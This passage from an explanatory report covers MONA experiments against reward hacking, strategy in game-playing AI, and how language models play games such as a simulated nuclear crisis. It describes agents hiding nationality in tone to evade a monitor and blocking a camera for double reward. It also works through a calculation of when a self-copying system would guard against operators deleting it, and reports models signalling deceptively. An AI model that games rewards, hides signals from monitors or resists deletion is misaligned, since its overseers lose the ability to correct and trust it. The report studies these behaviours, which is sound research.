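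In the second environment, a language model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it using only the rewritten version. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary learner hid nationality in its tone. When an applicant earned barely more than she spent, the model described her finances favourably if she was Welsh and warily if she was English. With MONA, the model made decisions about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference.

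The third was a grid world where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in for a double reward. An agent trained with MONA did not do this, while agents trained to consider rewards further ahead did. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this difference. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though at some horizons it still did well without cheating.

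MONA depends on keeping approval separate from results. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made after reading each rewritten application. The hidden signals returned because they influenced the copy's decisions and so earned approval.

MONA's main drawback is that an agent cannot learn excellent strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but proved brilliant. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that only prints the answers the tests expect, or misleading the overseer to win approval. It also doesn't remove motives that a model acquired elsewhere, such as from text. In 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because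 they considered the risks still limited and thought it better to try monitoring first.

### Which human habits come from human limits

People plan as they do partly because they can't do much calculation. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) traces many features of human thought to three limits: we have little time to learn, one brain each to compute with, and no way to copy its contents to anyone else. Machines need not share these limits, so he expects some machines to think differently.

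People break problems into subgoals because their computation is limited. The fastest human solvers of a Rubik's cube take around 50 moves, using memorised sequences to work through intermediate stages such as completing one side. Researchers with enough computation have shown that no position requires more than 20. The shortest solutions have little structure that a person could learn, so a machine stores them in a huge table. Go experts have similarly struggled to see the purpose of some moves by AI systems. Griffiths explains that the systems chose those moves for a small expected advantage many steps later, without aiming at any subgoal that a person would recognise.

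He describes the general trade-off with a theory called *rational metareasoning*, in which an agent chooses how much to think by weighing the expected benefit of more thought against what it would lose by thinking longer. Suppose another minute of thought would raise the expected value of a decision from 10 to 12. The agent should act now if it would lose 3 units of value by spending that minute, but keep thinking if it would lose only 0.01.

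But even a very powerful planner would probably need subgoals for large problems, though it might choose different ones from ours. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to search. Dividing the problem into four stages of five steps reduces that to 4 × 10⁵, or 400,000. Without subgoals, a computer a million times faster could search only six steps further.

These subgoals are stages in an agent's reasoning, whereas instrumental convergence is about what an agent has reason to pursue. A planner that searched every sequence of actions to the end would not need to treat having computers as a subgoal, but it could still buy them because the best sequences included buying them. Removing the human limit on computation could therefore change how a system reasons without removing its reasons to seek resources.

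Limited time also affects how people explore. Information is worth more to someone who will have many chances to use it, so Griffiths expects people to explore less and rely more on what they know as they get older. A system with no fixed lifespan would have less reason to make that shift. It could also learn from far more experience. A human life lasts less than a million hours, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from about as many words as a person could speak in 5,000 years. A system with that much data often doesn't need to draw strong conclusions from a few examples, as people must.

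A system without the limit on communication would have less reason to protect its own body, as Bostrom argued about software that can copy itself. In Griffiths's example, being eaten by a tiger might not be so bad for a system that had already passed on what it learned. Copies that could read each other's internal states would also have little need to teach, persuade or bargain among themselves. They would still need to do these things with people and with rival systems that hid their states.

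Griffiths expects machines to resemble us more when they face the same limits. A space probe with little power and a slow connection to Earth would be an example. Current language models seem to share one of our limits, since they can work through only a few steps internally. They write down intermediate steps for much the same reason people do long division on paper. If later models could take many more steps internally, this resemblance might disappear.

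## When the situation fixes the best strategy: evidence from game-playing systems

Systems that plan in very different ways may still choose the same move if the situation leaves only one good option. Games are a good place to look for this because their rules are exact, people have studied them for a long time, and several programs have mastered them without training on human games. Whether capable players choose the same moves depends largely on the kind of game.

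### Matching pennies and the side of the road

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar from the second if the coins match and pays a dollar if they differ. The game is *zero-sum* because whatever one player wins, the other loses. If the first player shows heads more than half the time, an opponent who always shows tails will beat him on average. He can prevent this kind of exploitation only by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability, and the same is true of his opponent.

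The answer is less obvious when the stakes are uneven. Suppose the first player wins $3 if both coins show heads and $1 if both show tails, but pays $2 if they differ. If he shows heads with probability p, he wins an average of 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 against heads and (1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p against tails. His worst-case average is highest when these are equal, at p = 3/8, where he loses an average of 12.5 cents a round. The second player can hold him to exactly that by also showing heads 3/8 of the time. The first player should therefore show heads less than half the time, even though matching on heads pays the most. Any player who solves the game correctly, human or not, would get the same answer because it depends only on the payoffs.

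John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, an average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent the first from exceeding. The strategies that achieve this form an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that a player who follows an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game won't lose on average, provided that the rules favour neither side. If the game has several equilibria, the players don't need to agree on one, because any pairing of their equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium.

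Driving, by contrast, has two equally good equilibria. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets 1 if both keep to their left or both keep to their right, and 0 if they crash. A driver who learned in London and one who learned in Paris may have perfect records at home and still crash into each other. Better reasoning about the road wouldn't help them, because nothing about the road favours either side. Game theorists call the problem of choosing between equilibria "equilibrium selection".

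### What AlphaZero rediscovered

Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, so every position has a fixed value under perfect play, though nobody knows that value for most positions. As players improve, they should therefore judge positions more alike. AlphaZero is a good test of this because it learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas that people use. They fed it positions from human games and trained probes on the network's internal activity to predict features of each position, such as king safety, piece mobility and the threat of checkmate. The probes recovered many of these features, often much more accurately than they could be predicted from the raw board. One probe accounted for over 75% of the variation in the overall scores that Stockfish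 8, a conventional chess engine, gave the positions.

AlphaZero also came to value the pieces much as people do. When McGrath and colleagues predicted its evaluations from piece counts alone, the weights approached the standard values that beginners learn. The network learned to count pieces before it accounted for king safety and mobility, which is roughly the order in which people learn.

The chess system's training rewarded only the result of the game, so an extra rook mattered only as a means of winning. Both players try to gain pieces even though their final goals are directly opposed. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, but the designers of chess guaranteed it by making pieces useful to both sides.

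The probes are weaker evidence about reasoning. They show that the network contains information about king safety, but not that it uses the information as a person would. McGrath and colleagues note that their method measures correlation, not causation. Some human concepts, many of them about pawns, were also hard or impossible to recover.

AlphaZero's range of opening chess moves narrowed during training, while the range used by human players widened over time. AlphaZero began by giving all 20 possible first moves the same probability, and in three training runs it ended with the equivalent of seven or eight equally likely moves. Before 1800, human players nearly always advanced the king's pawn, and their first moves had about as much variety as 1.3 equally likely options. By the end of the twentieth century, this had risen to 3.7. The directions of change are comparable, but the final levels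 aren't, because AlphaZero's training deliberately added randomness.

Separately trained versions of the same program can favour different moves. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and compared the versions' replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two versions gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%. The other two gave nearly as much to a small pawn move that people have traditionally preferred. According to chess theory, the two replies differ little in strength. So a position with a fixed value doesn't always have a single best move, because several moves may preserve that value.

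### What AlphaZero found that people had not

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero had but people lacked. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected, and found patterns of internal activity that separated the two. They then discarded every pattern that another network couldn't learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of them. They also discarded patterns that human games could explain just as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

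The researchers turned the remaining ideas into puzzles for four leading grandmasters. Each player solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%. Each test had only 12 puzzles for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, whose gain amounts to a single puzzle. All four studied AlphaZero's answers, so the scores can't show how much they would have improved from practice alone. The players also called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural", which is further evidence that the ideas were unfamiliar.

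In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, provoking the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king enough for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen a few moves later. Provoking a pawn is a familiar human tactic, but chess players learn not to give up a queen for lesser pieces. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero applies familiar concepts more flexibly because it never learned such rules of thumb.

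They also suggest that people and AlphaZero have different reasons for choosing a move. A person in a drawn position may complicate it, hoping the opponent will blunder, and one who is winning may simplify the game to finish it before getting tired. AlphaZero trained only against itself and gained nothing by winning quickly. The same position can therefore be a different strategic situation for each. If so, some of the disagreement comes from who their opponents are and whether they benefit from winning quickly, rather than from different ideas about chess.

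### Bluffing without guile

Poker differs from chess because players hide their cards from each other. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm presented Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It learned its basic strategy in eight days on a single server by playing copies of itself, with no data from human games. After each practice hand, it calculated how much better or worse its other possible actions would have done, and became more likely to choose the better ones. During real games, it searched for improvements to this strategy.

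The poker program Pluribus played 10,000 hands against thirteen professionals, five at a time. It won an average of 48 big blinds per thousand hands, where a big blind is the compulsory bet that one player makes at the start of a hand. That is a high win rate against professionals, though the standard error was 25.

Arithmetic is enough to produce bluffing, a strategy that seems very human. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and one round of betting left. You are equally likely to hold a certain winner or a certain loser, and can bet $100. If you bet only with winners, your opponent will always fold, so you win $100 half the time, or $50 on average. If you also bet with half of your losing hands, a third of your bets are bluffs, and an opponent who calls can expect 1/3 × $200 − 2/3 × $100 = $0, the same as from folding. At equilibrium she calls half the time. Your winning hands then earn an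 average of $150 and your bluffs break even, so you average $75. A program can find this mixture by practice without any idea of deceiving anyone. Pluribus stays unpredictable in a related way, by working out what it would do with every hand it might hold before it plays the one it has.

Pluribus's play matched one piece of professional poker wisdom and departed from another. Professionals advise against *limping*, which means entering a hand by matching the big blind instead of raising or folding, unless the player has already paid half of the big blind. Pluribus tried limping early in its training and gradually abandoned it. Professionals also consider it a mistake to *donk bet*, which means to open a betting round with a bet after ending the previous round with a call, but Pluribus did this far more often than they do.

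The minimax theorem doesn't cover six-player games, and nothing guaranteed that the poker program Pluribus would do well in one. Its success shows that self-play can produce excellent strategies in games with more than two players. But poker gives players little opportunity to help each other, so conventions matter less than they do in driving.

### Seven players on a map of Europe

Diplomacy gives players much more reason to cooperate. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and anyone who controls 18 wins. All players write their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's attack. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so each has to infer from the others' moves who is willing to cooperate.

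Early Diplomacy programs learned from people. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a program on more than 150,000 human games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, then trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. This was difficult because a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn. DORA reached superhuman strength in a two-player version, France against Austria. This version uses the same map and nearly all the same rules as the full game, but neither player has a potential ally.

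In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues put one DORA agent at a table with six agents that had learned from human data, and it underperformed. When they put one human-data agent among six DORAs, it did extremely badly. If the two kinds of agent had differed only in skill, the stronger kind should have done well when it was alone. The best explanation is that they had learned different conventions, as drivers in London and Paris learn to keep to different sides of the road. When the same basic training method began from a model of human play, it produced an agent that beat earlier human-derived agents by a wide margin, so the algorithm wasn't what held DORA back.

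*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) argues that self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, but that where cooperation matters, even infinite computing power cannot guarantee that it will produce good play with people. For example, an agent that learned to communicate by talking only to itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

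The paper's remedy, used in an agent called Diplodocus, is to pull the agent's play towards human play during training. A standard way to add such a pull is to choose each action a with a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is how often people choose the action, Q(a) is its expected score, and λ sets the strength of the pull. If keeping left and keeping right have the same expected score, the agent keeps to each side as often as people do. If one action is better, it may depart from human habits. Suppose 90% of people choose A, but B scores one point more. With λ = 1 the agent chooses B 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.25 it chooses B 86% of the time. The agent can therefore keep human conventions where they cost little and abandon human mistakes where they cost a lot.

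### Cooking with a stranger

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and Ho, 2019) found the same difficulty in a game where the players have exactly the same goal. In its version of the video game *Overcooked*, two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points by serving soup. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves. When they played with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents trained to work with that model. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly. The agents trained with the human model did better because they adapted to their partner.

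Training an agent with many different partners can help it cooperate with new ones, but only if the training partners differ in the right ways. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had trained with a varied set of partners and then worked with someone who wanted to cook only tomato soup. The agent added onions anyway, which ruined the orders. Its training partners had used different methods, but none had that preference.

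*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) had more success by training an agent on conventions chosen to differ from each other. In a study with 25 people in one kitchen layout, that agent was the only one of four to score above 3.25, the average people achieved with an expert human partner. The statistical evidence for this was weak (p = 0.045), but it suggests that a system can work well with people without sharing their habits, as long as it can recognise those habits.

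### Players that can copy themselves

A machine may also have abilities that people lack, which can change the best strategy. Bostrom and Griffiths both suggested that a system able to copy itself has less reason to protect any one body, and a small calculation shows how much less.

Suppose a system has a task worth 100 units, and there is a 20% chance that someone will destroy its machine before the task is done. The system can prevent this by guarding the machine, which uses up 5 units. If the system exists nowhere else, guarding saves an average of 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, so it should guard the machine. If a copy elsewhere could take over with a delay that loses only 2 units, guarding saves an average of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units, so it should leave the machine unguarded. This assumes that both copies have the same goal, and that the goal is to complete the task regardless of which copy does it.

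Copies help only against dangers that strike them separately. If an operator might instead delete every copy at once, preventing the deletion is again worth 20 units. Copying would therefore shift a system's efforts from guarding one machine to guarding whatever all the copies depend on. A system can reduce the shared danger by spreading the copies out, as Omohundro's chess robot did.

Copies of a program could also help each other against outsiders, but only if they recognise each other. In a second experiment with Pluribus, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of it. The copies could not deliberately collude, because Pluribus is not told who its opponents are, but they still won an average of 32 big blinds per thousand hands by playing well.

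### Programs that read each other

Recognition makes a great difference in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

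Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. Both players therefore defect and end up with 1 each, instead of the 2 each they would get by cooperating.

Now suppose each player submits a computer program that can read the other's source code before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* in 2004, according to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces discussion of such programs back to 1984.

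This cooperation is fragile because the programs defect if their code differs by even a single comment. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoids this by using mathematical logic to build programs that search for proofs about each other's behaviour. They can cooperate with programs written differently, but never with one that defects against them.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a simpler program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one program cooperates at random and the programs above it copy that move. With ε = 0.05, this takes about 20 levels of simulation on average. An opponent that always defects gets 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 on average, whereas it would get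 2 by cooperating. The method also works with programs whose code reveals little about how they will behave, such as neural networks, as long as one can run them.

Programs that can read each other's source code may still fail to cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that an equilibrium of the original game remains one when players submit programs that ignore each other's code. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, so the players again have to settle on one of several equilibria. They also need to know that the code they read is the code that will run. People can't inspect each other's minds, so they deal with similar problems through contracts and reputations. An AI system that could inspect its partners might not need either, and its best strategy would differ from a human's even if both had the same goal.

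### From closed games to open-ended strategy

The strongest agreement between people and machines comes from contests with fixed rules and directly opposed players. Those rules exclude most of the behavior that the instrumental convergence argument is about, such as buying more computers or resisting shutdown. AlphaZero also had a single final goal, whereas the argument concerns systems with many different ones. Its record is good evidence that very different learners can acquire the same subgoals from the same situation, but not that the subgoals on Bostrom's list are useful in the wider world.

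These programs also had an exact simulator in which they could play and lose any number of games. A company planning a takeover bid can't practise it a million times against the same rivals. Without that practice, even a very capable planner has to rely on an imperfect model of how others will respond, and two planners with different models may choose different strategies.

Even in zero-sum games, beating the best human players doesn't prove that a system has found the best strategy. Brown and Sandholm point out that AI systems beat top players at the video games *Dota 2* and *StarCraft 2*, but people learned to beat the systems after gaining more experience against them. They suggest this may be because the training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium.

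Outside games, conflict and cooperation usually come together. Two systems competing for the same server have almost opposed interests, so each would probably hide its plans and prepare for the other's best reply, as human rivals do. Trade and conversation depend much more on shared conventions. A system that needs people's help has reason to learn their conventions, and would then behave like a person even though it would never have found those conventions by reasoning alone. Whether it has that reason depends on who it deals with. Among six DORAs, the agent that had learned from people failed. If AI systems dealt mainly with each other, they might settle on their own conventions, and people would have to adapt to them.

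## How language models play strategic games compared with people

AlphaZero learned chess without any data from human games. Language models, by contrast, are trained on large amounts of text in which people explain rules, recall matches and argue about strategy. When a language model plays as a person would, the reason may be that this way of playing works well in the game, or that the model is reproducing what was in its training text.

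### Rock-paper-scissors against predictable opponents

As in matching pennies, the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, with all three moves equally likely. A player who does this wins only a third of the rounds, even against someone who always plays rock. To do better, she has to find a pattern in her opponent's moves.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and language models learn to exploit an opponent's patterns in repeated rock-paper-scissors. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people made 129,087 choices against simple bots. Each game lasted 300 rounds, and players got 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Some of the 15 bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's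 last move. Others tracked patterns in the opponent's play and countered them. A player who worked out a fixed rule could average at least 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.6 points a round, while random play averages 0.67.

The researchers had four language models play against the same bots for the same payoffs, with instructions based on those for the human players. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B. Each model made 90,000 choices.

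Both Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against the fixed-rule bots, while GPT OSS 120B won less often than people. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the most complex rule. The three stronger models had their largest advantage over people against the next two most complex rules, where people also did little better than chance. These models found the patterns sooner, but people eventually won about as often. GPT OSS 120B won less often as a game went on, perhaps because it couldn't use a long history. Wang and colleagues contrast their results with a 2024 study of a ten-round version of the game, in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play and GPT-4 did worse than people.

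### What the players seem to keep track of

Win rates don't show how players chose their moves. Wang and colleagues therefore used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. A program scored well if it predicted a player's next move accurately and was simple enough for a person to understand. For each kind of player, the researchers examined the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

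All of these programs have the same two parts. One learns the value of each move from the points it has earned, and the other predicts the opponent's next move from a record of their past moves. The programs differ mainly in the size of that record. The human program counts only how often the opponent has played each move, which takes three numbers. The Gemini programs count how often each move has followed each of the three moves, which takes nine, and the GPT 5.1 program uses 27.

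Suppose a bot always goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The human program's count shows that the bot plays each move a third of the time, which doesn't help predict the next move. Gemini's table shows that paper always follows rock. The human program can learn to beat the bot through its first part, which stores a separate value for each move after every combination of the two players' previous moves. But it has to learn the right reply to rock separately for each of the three moves it might have made itself. This would fit the finding that people took longer to find the patterns but ended up winning about as often.

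The study provides evidence about whether people and models make the same moves, and weaker evidence about whether they reason in the same way. The program fitted to people predicted people's moves better than the programs fitted to the models did, but it predicted the models' moves less well. The program fitted to each of the three stronger models also predicted the other two models' moves well, so these models played more like one another than like people.

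The evidence about reasoning is weaker because a program can predict a player's moves without working as the player does, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The two shared parts may partly reflect published theories of how people play, which Gemini 2.5 Flash could draw on when it wrote the programs. Some of the models' advantage may be better memory, since they could apparently consult the earlier rounds in their context while people had to remember them. The human program describes an average player, and an expert might keep track of more. The study provides no evidence about subgoals because the experimenters told everyone what to aim for.

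### A simulated nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied a much richer game, a nuclear crisis between two fictional superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the national leaders. Each pair of models played each other six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

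On each turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next action. After that, it declared an intended action, which Payne calls its signal, and chose its actual action. Accidents sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one.

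Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the 21 games (20 games) and strategic nuclear threats in 76% (16 games). He gave each action a score that the models could not see, and counted any action scored at or above a limited nuclear strike as tactical use. That range includes two actions that only threaten a strategic attack, so the 95% may overstate how often nuclear weapons were used. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action chosen by GPT-5.2.

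No model chose any of the eight available concessions. The mildest action any model took was returning to its pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of all choices. Nuclear strikes and strategic threats rarely made an opponent back down. One of Payne's tables shows this happening after 4 of 28 such actions (14%), but his main text gives 18%.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached "tactical use" | Games in which it reached a strategic threat | Actions that matched its signal |
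|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 50% |

The table's win counts exclude games that models played against themselves. GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. It was usually restrained when there was no deadline and lost all three of those games against Claude, but it beat Claude in all three games with a deadline. In one of those wins, the side holding more territory after turn 15 would get all the mining rights in a disputed region. GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 15, ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

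Payne suggests that OpenAI's training from human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that certain defeat could override. He also warns that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. In one scenario with a deadline, the instructions said that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. But GPT-5.2 also escalated in the dispute over mining rights, which carried no such threat. A short planning horizon could explain that choice, because nothing after turn 15 could affect the result.

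### Did the models deceive each other?

Payne's main evidence of deception is the difference between what the models signaled and what they did. Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Its more serious actions went further than it had announced in 70% of cases in the middle range and 60% in the highest. Payne interprets this as a plan to build trust while the stakes were low and exploit it when they were high. Gemini's actions departed from its signals half the time, and it did more than it had announced about as often as it did less. When GPT-5.2 departed from a signal, it more often did less than it had announced.

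The design makes this hard to interpret. According to the paper's appendix, an opponent saw a signal only on the following turn, next to the action that had accompanied it, although another passage in the appendix describes signals as communication within the turn. If signals were delayed, a false one could damage or improve a player's reputation but couldn't mislead the opponent about the move it described. Payne also quotes Claude as acknowledging its strategy, but in the quotation Claude is explaining why it is going beyond the action it predicted from its opponent, as the instructions required. It does not mention going beyond its own signal.

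Some of the most human-looking reasoning also came from the instructions. Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, which resembles President Nixon's "madman theory" of appearing irrational to frighten an enemy. But the profile of one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable and said that this kept his adversaries guessing. Models also often wrote about protecting their credibility in scenarios that stated backing down would destroy it. These passages therefore provide little evidence about whether models would form such subgoals on their own.

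The rules also encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The models did not see this formula, but they could see how territory changed after each turn. A planner that cared only about winning would have had good reason to refuse concessions, even if it had never read about nuclear strategy. Payne's study is mainly evidence about moves, and because it had no human players, it cannot show whether people would have made the same moves under these rules.

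### What the critics say, and the missing human players

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who study nuclear escalation and wargaming, call Payne's work thoughtful in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), but argue that treating games between language models as wargames is a mistake. In their view, the purpose of a wargame is to study human judgement under pressure, including how players use their professional experience and explain their decisions afterwards, whereas a game between models provides data about models.

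They also think the escalation is what one should expect from the training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve, while far less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials mostly express their doubts in private, so a model trained on public documents would learn the threats but few of the doubts.

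Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible but stress that it is uncertain. It does not easily account for the differences between the models. All three companies presumably trained on much of the same strategic literature, yet two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a game between two copies of Claude escalated to nuclear use by the fourth turn. Later training, or the way each model handled the scenario, must also have mattered.

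In his paper, Payne already accepts part of the criticism. He describes his results as a study of "machine psychology" and says that simulations can inform strategy only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. He also considers the objection that the Cold War setting told the models how to behave. He answers that each model played both sides and kept its own style, and that models with identical instructions behaved very differently. This shows that the setting did not fully determine their play, but it doesn't show how they would have played without it.

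Calibrating models against people requires both to play the same game. Max Lamparth and colleagues did this in 2024 with language models and national security experts, using a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and did not respond meaningfully to differences between opponents. This is direct evidence against convergence on the same moves, at least for the models of that time. Those models are well out of date, and Payne notes that such studies usually involve a single decision or a very simple set of payoffs. Comparing models with experts is still a better design for this question than Payne's own, because both groups read the same scenario, so a difference between them cannot come from the scenario.

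### Games that nobody has played before

Another way to limit the influence of training text is to use new games. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a generator of two-player card games with betting and hidden information. One game uses a deck of eight cards, lets players pay to look at an opponent's card, and includes a round in which both players choose at the same time whether to press, hold or bluff. The researchers selected 50 varied games and had twelve language models, the latest from September 2026, play more than 40,000 matches.

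The researchers calculated equilibrium strategies for 27 of the games. Against an opponent that followed the equilibrium, the five strongest models broke even, while the three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips a deal. The strong models therefore did not fail just because a game was new. The share of the weaker models' decisions that were as good as any available fell from 89% in the easiest third of the games to 69% in the hardest third. For the strong models, it fell from 98% to 93%. The researchers could score only two of the 16 hardest games this way, because the rest were too large to solve.

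The strong models could have broken even without learning the equilibrium strategy. In the earlier poker example, a player who never bluffed would do just as well against an equilibrium opponent, because the bluffs only broke even. She would do worse only if the opponent noticed and stopped calling. Shadarevian and colleagues found that models generally did not randomise as an equilibrium player would, and that the strongest almost always gave the same answer in the same situation. They estimated that an opponent could gain only a little from this, but assumed that the models' other moves followed the equilibrium.

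The models also did worse when they had to guess an opponent's strategy. In one test, they played against fixed programs, and the researchers scored them from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored about 1 when it could read a description of the program's strategy and 0.81 when it could not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 1 with the description and 0.71 without it. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model in the tournament, scored 0.53 either way, so it apparently couldn't use the description.

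Models that wrote more about their opponents did not win more chips in the games where the opponent mattered most. Models that wrote more about hidden cards and planning ahead did tend to do better in the games that needed those skills. Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier matches, so they had little chance to learn about an opponent. But in rock-paper-scissors, they had 300 rounds to find a pattern.

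*GENSTRAT* had no human players, but one of its results is relevant to whether models converge with each other. When Shadarevian and colleagues gave different models identical situations, models of similar strength chose the same move more often than models from the same company did. We should expect this if the game rewards certain moves and stronger players find them. The result is weaker evidence about how the models reason, and it is no evidence about subgoals because every model had instructions to win as many chips as possible.

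### When a model's belief and its move don't match

A model may also work out what its opponent is likely to do and then fail to act on it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looked for such failures in three fairly small models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest game, a model repeatedly chose between actions A and B against an opponent who chose A with a fixed probability. The researchers asked the model to estimate that probability, and also trained a probe to estimate it from the model's internal activity just before it chose.

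Suppose action A earns the model 6 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while action B earns 3 and 5 respectively. If the model believes the opponent has a 70% chance of playing A, then A is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 points on average and B is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6, so the model should choose A. If it chooses each action half the time, it averages only 4.2 points, even if its belief is accurate.

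Sobotka and colleagues found losses of this kind in all three models. In about 95% of games, choosing the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over choosing at random. This was partly because the models favoured one of the letters labelling the actions, regardless of the payoffs.

The model may not have worked out the probe's estimate itself. In this game, the opponent's strategy is close to the proportion of times it has played A so far, and a simple predictor that read only the history did nearly as well as the probe. The models' stated beliefs are better evidence of what they had worked out. These beliefs were usually less accurate than the probe, but the models would also have earned more by acting on them.

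Changing a model's belief about its opponent had a limited effect on its choices. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to represent a different opponent, its choices moved in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt had a stronger effect, but didn't reliably improve the model's results.

The models' beliefs about their opponents became less reliable when they had to combine several steps. All the models could estimate how often an opponent played A, but their accuracy sometimes fell almost to chance when they also had to work out which of two strategies a rational opponent would follow and then decide which one fitted the history better. They also remembered the first and last rounds better than the middle ones, as people often do with a list. Over a long game, they responded too little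 to new evidence.

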